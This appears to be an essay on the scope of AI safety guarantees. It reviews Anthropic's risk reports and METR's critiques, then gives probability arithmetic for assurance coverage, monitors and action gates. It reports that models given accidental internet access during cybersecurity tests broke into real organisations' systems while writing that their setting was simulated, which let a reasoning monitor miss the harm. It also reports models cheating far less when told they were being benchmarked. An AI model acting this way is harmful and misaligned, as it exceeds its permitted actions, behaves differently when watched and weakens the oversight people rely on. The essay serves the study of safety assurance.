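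How far Model 2 appears to be ahead of Mythos 5 depends on the test. On a general capability index, it led by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month's progress. On a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give it a broad range of skills. A rule that extended an old verdict to any model within two index points would have covered Model 2, even though it was much better at the work most relevant to automated AI research.

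### What METR accepted

METR generally agreed with Anthropic's ratings but was less satisfied with its arguments. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that the Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

The May review of February's claims about automated research was harsher. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier findings that people's estimates in such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which is 6% of a sample of 16. Even if all 16 had said no and were a random sample, as many as 17% of similar staff might have said yes.

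METR also objected to Anthropic's argument because it addressed whether a model could fully automate research, and AI could make research dangerously fast well before that. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion without the later evidence from METR's own tests and from public use. METR's verdict did not cover Mythos Preview, so any assurance about that newer model required a new assessment.

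Evidence from public use will be missing for some of the models that matter most. If Anthropic never releases Model 2, people outside the company can't observe what it does, so they will learn of its misuse or misconduct only if Anthropic finds and reports it.

For the August report, METR had more access to information about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters even if the risk was low, because a threshold is supposed to mark when an old argument no longer holds. If outsiders and the developer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it, the developer may go on using that argument too long.

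Anthropic also changed the wording of this threshold in the same report. Thezvi thinks the new wording is acceptable but harder to follow, and expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody would set strict rules if they could never relax them. But whenever a threshold changes, readers should check whether the latest model would have crossed the old one.

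The review of the misalignment section was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, as they explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find a weak step in its argument, but they have little chance of finding something the developer forgot to include.

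### Filters that were not running

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those in which someone seems to want help with a biological weapon. It introduced them in May 2025 with Opus 4, the first of its models for which it could not clearly rule out this danger. From then on, its assurance depended more on the classifiers blocking such conversations than on the model being unable to help.

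The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback on their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and in that time about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February report, and it has since downgraded that report's verdict.

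The 133 million are unfiltered exchanges, not attempts at misuse, and most contractors were presumably just doing their jobs. But 50,000 people are too many to trust without checks. If one in 10,000 wanted help with a weapon, that would be five people.

Testing the filters more thoroughly would not have exposed this gap. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests wherever it runs, but 5% of harmful requests arrive on platforms where it doesn't run. About 6% of all harmful requests then get through, six times the 1% measured in testing. The share would be higher if people who wanted help with a weapon learned which platforms had no filter. Someone could have found the gap without knowing any biology, by listing every place where people could use the model and checking whether the filter was on.

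### Offline tests that were online

Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. An outside partner built the tests, and the instructions told the models they had no internet access. In some cases, a configuration error gave them access, and in four incidents models broke into real organisations' systems. In one of these, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

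Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents involving six runs. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant records had missed some. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

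Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This is far stronger evidence than the earlier search, but it is still limited, because the scan excluded 98% of the records from review and Claude, which reviewed the rest, is Anthropic's own model.

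The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. After the first disclosures, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic objecting that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Thezvi raises the same problem with the August report, in which Anthropic relies partly on noticing if its models misbehave. The objection is fair when applied to how Anthropic monitored its tests, but weaker against the safeguards on released models, because those were switched off for these tests.

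Anthropic later checked which safeguards would have worked and found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Claim 5 rests on the assumption that a model planning serious harm will show signs of it, yet here a model's written reasoning led a monitor to miss real harm even though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

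Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned task and did not coordinate with each other, so the incidents are not evidence of scheming. It attributes their conduct to recklessness and to a biased reading of the evidence about where they were. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that it had never run a cybersecurity test that combined conflicting signs of whether the environment was real with a task that could not be solved within the rules.

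According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since added a classifier for cases where a model unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Protection no longer depends on the configuration being right, but it does depend on the classifier detecting the problem.

### Evaluation awareness can change between models

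Testers usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. These incidents raised the opposite problem, since models did real damage while writing that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted those statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

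Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with changed evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not much change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the setting was simulated, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to how they would behave on a real network.

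Later models appear to be more sensitive to testing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treats an audit as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. Test results are too optimistic if the model becomes more careful in tests, and too pessimistic if it becomes careless because nothing seems real.

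A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be. In it, peralice put models in a setting designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

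A tester who assumed that the line made no difference would have been nearly right about Fable 5.1, but would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single setting, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The result is a reason to repeat this check on every new model, but not to apply the factor of five elsewhere.

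### Google DeepMind's exclusions

Google DeepMind limits its assurances differently. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a research plan for AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental tasks. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and sets aside goal drift (changes in a system's aims over time) and new kinds of risk that might come with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

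Anthropic's report has a date and a list of models, so readers can see when it no longer applies. Google DeepMind's plan reaches further ahead, but it applies only up to a certain level of ability. Readers can't look up when AI passes that level, and the tests that might detect it could have stopped registering gains by then. The plan also assumes that capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. Anthropic's report lists the failure of much the same assumption among its limitations.

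Leaving out goal drift matters little if a system works for a few minutes and then starts afresh, but it matters more for agents that work for days, keep notes and pass tasks to each other. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that the models had adopted new goals in that time, but the runs are too few and too short to be much evidence about an agent that works for months.

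Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also relied on inability, so both it and Anthropic have used arguments that will stop working as their models become more capable. Anthropic's repeated reports at least show that it is revising its argument as this happens.

### Is a dated claim better than none?

A defender of these reports can say that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a claim about next year's models would be mostly guesswork. Outsiders can check a claim about named models on a given date, and a developer can withdraw it. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, downgraded an earlier verdict on biological risk, and published the facts that embarrassed it. Thezvi was sceptical of such reports at first but now values them, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

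This is a good defence of publishing the reports but a less convincing one of relying on them, because checking takes time. When the review of the most carefully checked assurance was published, Anthropic had already improved on the models it covered. The August report describes the models of 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. By then Anthropic had tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and within a week peralice was reporting the results for Fable 5.2.

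The reports are also much more useful for deciding whether to use a model than for deciding whether to train its successor. When the developer makes the second decision, the only finished assurance, such as "low risk from Mythos 5", is about the present model. Anthropic covers part of this gap by considering the ways a misaligned model could corrupt the next one. But a successor could also become dangerous simply by being more capable, and the report's listed limitations include the possibility that this happens suddenly.

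## Estimating how much risk a guarantee removes

A guarantee limits harm only within its scope, so even a perfect one removes little of the risk if most of it lies outside that scope. Rough values for three probabilities are enough to estimate how much risk a guarantee removes.

### The covered share

Let s be the probability that all of a guarantee's assumptions hold over some period. Let r₁ be the chance of serious harm if they do, and r₂ the chance if at least one fails. Then:

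total risk = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

The first term is the risk inside the scope and the second is the risk outside it. The covered share is the first term as a fraction of the total:

covered share = s × r₁ ÷ (s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂)

This counts all serious harms as equally bad. If some are worse than others, r₁ and r₂ can stand for average losses instead of chances.

Suppose the invoice company makes these estimates for its agent over a year. The table compares two possible sets of figures, both invented.

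| | Outside much more dangerous | Inside and outside equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scope holds (s) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of serious harm inside (r₁) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Chance of serious harm outside (r₂) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Risk inside | 0.00095 | 0.019 |
| Risk outside | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total risk | 0.01095 | 0.02 |
| Covered share | 8.7% | 95% |

A perfect guarantee removes all the risk within its scope. In the first case, it lowers the yearly chance of serious harm from about 1.1% to 1%, a reduction of under 9%. In the second case, it removes 95% of the risk. The company could truthfully say in both cases that its assumptions hold 95% of the time, but a buyer who took this to mean that the guarantee covers 95% of the risk would be right only in the second.

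The 0.2 in the first case is an average over very different events. Suppose it breaks down like this, with at most one assumption failing in any year:

| What happens during the year | Chance | Chance of serious harm if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| A skilled fraudster targets the agent | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| The surrounding software changes | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
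| The agent behaves differently in use than in tests | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

The rarest event contributes the most risk, over four times as much as everything the guarantee covers. If the company extended its guarantee to cover skilled fraudsters, the share of risk covered would rise from 8.7% to 36%.

Engineers who design fault-tolerant computers have used a similar calculation since the early 1990s. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, calls the probability that an assumption X holds in the real system its "assumption coverage", and writes:

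Pr(property in the real system) = Pr(property, given X) × Pr(X holds) + ε

ε accounts for cases in which X fails but the system has the property anyway. Assumption coverage corresponds to s, so it is 95% in both of the company's cases and can't be used to distinguish them.

Powell also shows that a weaker assumption, which is more likely to hold, doesn't always make a system more dependable. A group of computers that has to survive one faulty member needs two machines if faulty machines simply stop, but four if they might do anything, such as sending false messages. The four-machine design works however a machine fails, but four machines are more likely than two to have two faults at once, which would defeat either design.

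The value of s can vary widely for the same proof. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant system for aerospace, and one of its services has a proof that assumes there are not too many faults. *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) modelled 12,600 configurations of the system. The chance that this assumption fails during a one-hour mission ranged from less than 1 in 100 billion to more than 1 in 1,000. A buyer who knew only that the service was proven correct would not know where in this range their system fell.

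### More exposure can cancel the gain

In the company's first case, a perfect guarantee leaves a risk of 0.01, all of it outside the scope. If that remaining risk rises by 0.00095, or 9.5%, it cancels the guarantee's benefit. This would happen if the chance of leaving the scope rose from 5% to just under 5.5%. If thieves always take as much as they can, raising the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $10,950 would also cancel the reduction in expected losses.

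In general, the increase in exposure outside the scope that cancels a perfect guarantee is the covered share divided by the uncovered share. In the second case this is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so that exposure could grow to twenty times its original level before the company lost the whole gain, and the agent would then be outside the scope all the time.

The guarantee may cause the increase in exposure, because people may relax their checks and an agent that has passed its tests usually gets more work. The extra work may be worth the extra risk, but a company that cites the guarantee to justify that work should first check that the guarantee covers it.

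### The chance that the argument is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the guarantee holds within its scope, but the argument for it may contain an unnoticed mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that for very small risks, this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk.

Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

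P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would almost certainly be due to something that the argument left out or treated incorrectly.

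One flawed argument in 1,000 may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background, the model applies it to the problem, and the calculation gets the number out. If T, M and C mean that these are good enough for the purpose, and the calculation's correctness doesn't depend on the other two, then:

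P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

| Part | Historical failure | Possible failure in the company's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it | An agent's past conduct is a poor guide to its future conduct |
| Model | The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 | The test tasks were not independent |
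| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric | A script counted some failed tests as passed |

If the company put these probabilities at 0.99, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance of a flaw would be about 12%. Even the last of the three deserves some doubt. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors. Based on figures like these, Ord and colleagues suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation in a risk assessment.

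Their main case is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

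The safety argument did have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. This example therefore supports the claim that expert arguments contain flaws better than the claim that those flaws hide danger. The formula separates these two questions, and the second, P(X | not A), is usually harder to answer.

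A flawed argument can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But if an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Likewise, doubt about an argument that something is nearly certain lowers the estimate. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

Others object that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never be removed. Ord and colleagues accept this but say that the doubt can shrink, for instance if a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion. The remaining doubt is acceptable if P(X | not A) × P(not A) is small enough for the stakes. They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one in a billion risk would still become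 about one in ten million.

Engineers face the same problem with ordinary safety claims. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The assessor can conclude only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming one failure in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would leave this limit practically unchanged. Use without accidents lowers the limit slowly. If the assessor is 80% sure of a claim of 1 in 100,000, about 1,000 uses without an accident bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed rate.

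People often treat a figure they are fairly sure of as if it were certain. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a computer system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Its designers wanted the system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine how the remaining doubt affects such a claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the system meets the 1 in 1,000 figure, but knows nothing about how often it fails if it doesn't. In that case it might fail every time, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the accepted figure. Later testing of the Sizewell software supported the 1 in 1,000 claim, so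 this worst case was probably far too pessimistic there.

For the invoice company, the effect of a possible flaw in the argument for a perfect guarantee depends on how dangerous the agent would be if the argument were flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 2%. If the agent would then be no more dangerous than the company previously thought, this possibility adds only 0.00002 to the yearly risk. But if a flaw would mean that the chance of serious harm inside the scope is really 0.05, it adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.00095, which is as much as the guarantee was supposed to remove.

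### How assumptions accumulate

If a guarantee has ten independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With the company's first set of risks, 0.001 inside and 0.2 outside, the covered share would be 0.7%. For all ten assumptions to have a 95% chance of holding together, each would need a chance of about 99.5%.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, and it depends on seven components. For 95% confidence in the claim, each component needs about 99.3%, which they consider extremely difficult to reach with current understanding of frontier AI. When they gave the components illustrative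 values between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave 17% confidence in the claim. The requirements for the whole safety case would be stricter still.

The arithmetic also tends to give more thorough arguments lower scores. The company's statement names three assumptions outright, which at 95% each give 86%. The full list has eight, which give 66% for the same agent. An author could therefore raise the score by leaving assumptions out, so a reader should include an estimate for unlisted assumptions and make it more pessimistic when the list is short.

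Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences as a general method. Suppose an argument deals with three separate hazards that account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and an assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident about them. Multiplying gives 68%, but weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 90.5%, because a failure on one hazard doesn't undo the work on the others. Multiplication is still right for Barrett's example, where each step is useful only if the previous one worked. It is also a sensible starting point for a guarantee's scope, because every assumption has to hold.

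It assumes, however, that the failures are independent. If they aren't, the probability that ten assumptions all hold, when each has a 95% chance of holding, could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two ever fail in the same year, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up, and 95% if they always fail together. A shared cause of failure therefore makes the guarantee more likely to apply. But when that cause occurs, the assumptions all fail at once, so r₂ is probably higher too.

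For backups, where one working safeguard is enough, shared causes of failure only add risk, as the flooded generators at Fukushima showed. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* reports that in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same software, the versions tended to fail together more often than independence would predict, though using several still helped on average. If nobody knows how strongly failures are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives to see whether the difference matters. It does in the example of the ten assumptions, where the outside risk is ten times as large at one end of the range as at the other.

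### When an adversary chooses the case

A fraudster chooses which invoices to send, so an average over possible tricks understates the risk. The company should instead multiply the chance of an attack by the success rate of the best trick the attacker is likely to find. In the breakdown of the company's risk, a skilled fraudster had a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose that figure is an average over many tricks, one of which works 90% of the time. If the fraudster finds that trick, the contribution from fraud rises from 0.003 to 0.027, the total risk more than triples, and the covered share falls to 2.7%.

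The chance of an attack also varies with how much money the agent handles and how easily fraudsters can find a gap, so last year's rate may be far too low once the company lets the agent handle larger payments. An agent that schemes could also choose when to act.

### Working with unknown probabilities

Nobody can measure the chance that an agent will behave differently in use than in tests. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that people have to use rough, disputed probabilities whenever they can't avoid a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per flight, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Calculations that use such estimates should carry the whole range through to the result.

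The covered share depends only on s and on how many times as dangerous the outside is as the inside:

| Chance that the scope holds | Outside 10 times as dangerous | 200 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 66% | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 91% | 33% | 17% |

The company's first set of figures is in the middle of the table. A large company would probably have more than one year in twenty outside the scope, so its figures would be nearer the top row.

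A break-even value is often easier to judge than a probability. If the scope holds 95% of the time, the guarantee covers less than half the risk when operating outside the scope is more than 19 times as dangerous as operating inside it. If the scope holds 99% of the time, the threshold is 99 times. The company's treasurer may not know whether the chance of serious harm outside the scope is 5% or 40%. But if the chance inside is 0.1%, those are 50 and 400 times as high, so the treasurer can be confident that a guarantee whose scope holds 95% of the time leaves most of the risk.

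The same method can test whether a guarantee is worth its price. Suppose it costs $40,000 a year and a serious harm would cost $10 million. To break even, the guarantee must reduce the yearly chance of harm by 0.004, but even a perfect guarantee would reduce it by only 0.00095, which is worth $9,500. The chance of serious harm inside the scope would have to be at least 0.42%, over four times the company's estimate, for the guarantee to pay for itself through risk reduction. Spending the $40,000 on reducing the risk outside the scope instead would break even if it cut that risk by 40%.

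Ord and colleagues did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster occurred then had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

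This doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety report may well have been far below the break-even value of 0.15%, since a mistake in a report doesn't make black holes any more likely to form. But the collider's defenders had to argue that the chance was below that value.

It is also easy to make the range too narrow. Driscoll observes in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call some failures "not credible" when they are far more likely than the safety requirements allow. Price mainly argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The company can leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a late payment out of its calculation, but not the same chance that the agent empties its accounts.

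Bloomfield and Rushby note that some experts distrust such numbers because they suggest more precision than anyone has. They cite *Challenger*, where managers relied on figures that ignored much of the uncertainty. But words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the decision to go ahead. A range is usually clearer than a single number or a phrase, and if the company's decision changes within the range, the company at least knows which number to investigate.

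### What the formula misses

A covered share of 8.7% can make a guarantee look almost useless, but the formula counts only the harm that the guarantee prevents directly.

A guarantee can also rule out some causes of a failure. If money goes missing and a proof shows that the agent can pay only approved accounts, investigators can start with whoever approved the account instead of with the agent. That may help the company stop a fraud sooner, even though the guarantee doesn't cover fraud. Some repairs made to achieve a guarantee also help in cases it excludes. A change that stops the agent from misreading printed digits might also help it read handwritten ones.

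Estimating confidence in a safety case numerically can help people decide what to check next. Barrett and colleagues compared two doubts about their safety case. Settling the first in the developer's favour would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling the second would raise it only to 20%. They propose ranking doubts by this effect and by how likely each is to prove justified, divided by the effort of investigating it. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, whatever their score. The ranking can be useful even if the confidence figures are too rough to support a decision about releasing the model.

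The largest benefit may come from using the system only where the guarantee applies. If the company stops the agent whenever the payment software changes, and restarts it only after new tests, it removes most of the 0.003 that such changes contribute to the risk. That is about three times what a perfect guarantee removes directly. The company knows when to stop the agent because the guarantee covers only an unchanged set-up. This works only for exclusions that someone can recognise in time, such as a software update that comes with a notice. An agent that has begun to behave differently from how it did in tests may give no sign, and that was the largest risk in the company's breakdown.

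## Deciding what to do about the excluded cases

In the company's first set of figures, the yearly chance of serious harm from the excluded cases is 0.01, about ten times the risk inside the scope. The company can keep the agent inside the scope, monitor whether the assumptions still hold, have the agent stop safely when they don't, or find a second argument that covers the excluded cases. It can also agree in advance which events will reopen the question, or decide not to use the agent. It will probably need several of these, because a software update, a fraudster and a scheming agent call for different responses.

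### Keeping the system inside its scope

Makers of self-driving cars write down the conditions a car is built for, such as types of road and weather, and call these conditions its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so engineers assess its risks against those stated conditions.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that developers should do the same for AI in general. Most audits examine a model's general properties without settling what people will use it for. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf considers this intractable, because there are too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators don't assess vehicles in general either. They approve a particular design against particular requirements. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate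 risk assessment for each intended use, organised under five headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Paying purchase invoices, but not payroll or contracts |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, supervises or is affected by the system | Accounts staff, suppliers, reviewers |
| Vector | Parts and interfaces through which harm can enter or spread | Emailed invoices, the link to the payment system |
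| Protected characteristics | Groups on whom harm may fall unequally | Suppliers who write in other languages |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Money, bank details |

The company still has to enforce these limits. Software can reject any invoice that is handwritten, comes from a new supplier or exceeds $10,000, which ensures that the invoices it accepts meet some of the guarantee's assumptions. But a program can't measure a supplier's honesty the way a car can measure rain. A fraudster who has taken over a regular supplier's email account can send a typed invoice for $9,000, which would pass all three checks. Managers will also be tempted to widen the limits, because someone has to deal with every rejected invoice.

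Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, but leaves open how to estimate likelihoods for AI systems. Specifying an agent's domain therefore doesn't show how often the agent will leave it.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues built monitors for two simulated machines with safety proofs in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). The machines were a car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that had to stay within range of a pipeline. Each monitor estimates the probability that one of the proof's assumptions holds, and the system combines the estimates, for instance by multiplying them. Estimates of 90% and 80% would then give 72% confidence that the proof applies. When that figure drops, the system can switch to a backup controller or call for help.

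Monitoring a proof's assumptions works only if a broken assumption usually means danger. It did in these two cases, since the car stayed safe only 18% of the time when an assumption was false, and the underwater vehicle only 6%. If a proof assumes much more than safety requires, its monitor will keep raising false alarms.

Given a safe moment and an unsafe one, the combined monitors assigned more confidence to the safe one over 70% of the time for the car and over 80% of the time for the underwater vehicle, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases. When the researchers tuned the monitors to be more cautious, one of the car's monitors became less cautious in its most confident predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

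For the invoice agent, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful departures from the scope in time to stop them cuts the excluded risk from 0.01 to 0.001. But suppose the company builds the monitor from the same 30,000 test records as the guarantee, so that it flags any task that doesn't look like the normal ones in those records. It catches every change in the payment software, and these changes account for 0.003 of the risk. It misses the fraudster, whose invoices look normal, and the scheming agent, which behaves normally until it acts. This monitor catches only 30% of the harmful departures and cuts the risk only to 0.007, because it relies on the same records as the guarantee.

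A buyer who hears that a monitor catches 90% of departures should ask which kinds it catches. The company can stage some departures, using hired fraudsters and altered software, and count the results separately for each kind. A monitor could catch 95 of 100 staged departures and still remove little risk if the five it misses are all frauds.

### Blocking an action when a check fails

A monitor also needs a rule for what happens after a warning. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes Runtime Assurance Contracts, under which an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check, or gate. The gates test, for example, whether the agent's information is up to date, whether the component doing the work is approved for it, and whether a qualified reviewer has time to look. If the agent fails a gate or the result is unknown, it must retry, switch to another component, pass the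 decision to a person, wait or stop. If no reviewer can answer before the deadline, the agent must wait or stop, and the action is never approved by default.

Many systems instead add up risk scores, which lets a good result on one check make up for a bad one on another. In one vendor's introductory example, software quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for passwords scores 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so it gets through. Zabolotnii proves that when each check gives a yes or no, and any one can give a warning without the others, a weighted sum makes the same decisions as the gates only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At that setting, any single warning blocks the action.

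Zabolotnii tested both rules on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. The vendor's example settings let through 56 of the 63 changes that a rule should have blocked outright, and the gates let through none. But Zabolotnii had written both the gates and the cases. When another company's AI model wrote new cases, given only the policy and a description of the gates, the gates let through 35 of 79 bad changes. If we exclude faults in the test itself and problems the gates were never meant to detect, the gates missed 16 of 62. A well-tuned weighted sum missed the same 16, because both rules depend on the same detectors. Strict gates would therefore not help the company's 30% monitor detect a fraud.

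Zabolotnii also acknowledges that refusing to act can cause harm, through delayed medical care, denied services, downtime or unequal access to scarce reviewers. The study didn't measure these harms in real use. They could be large even for invoices. Suppose the agent makes 200,000 payments a year and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them. Clearing the 2,000 stopped payments at ten minutes each would take staff about 330 hours. If each stopped payment also had a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing serious harm, say because a supplier of safety equipment stops deliveries, the stops would add 0.01 to the yearly risk, which is more than a 90% monitor removes.

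### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Developers can train the agent itself to notice when its training hasn't prepared it for a situation, instead of relying on a separate monitor. Plaut proposes this research agenda in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, which attributes many safety failures to distribution shift. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase matters. Plaut thinks developers can't prevent such situations or train a robot to guess right every time, so the robot should recognise them and ask for help, or take a safe fallback action until help arrives. One person could then supervise many agents, because each would ask only when it needed to.

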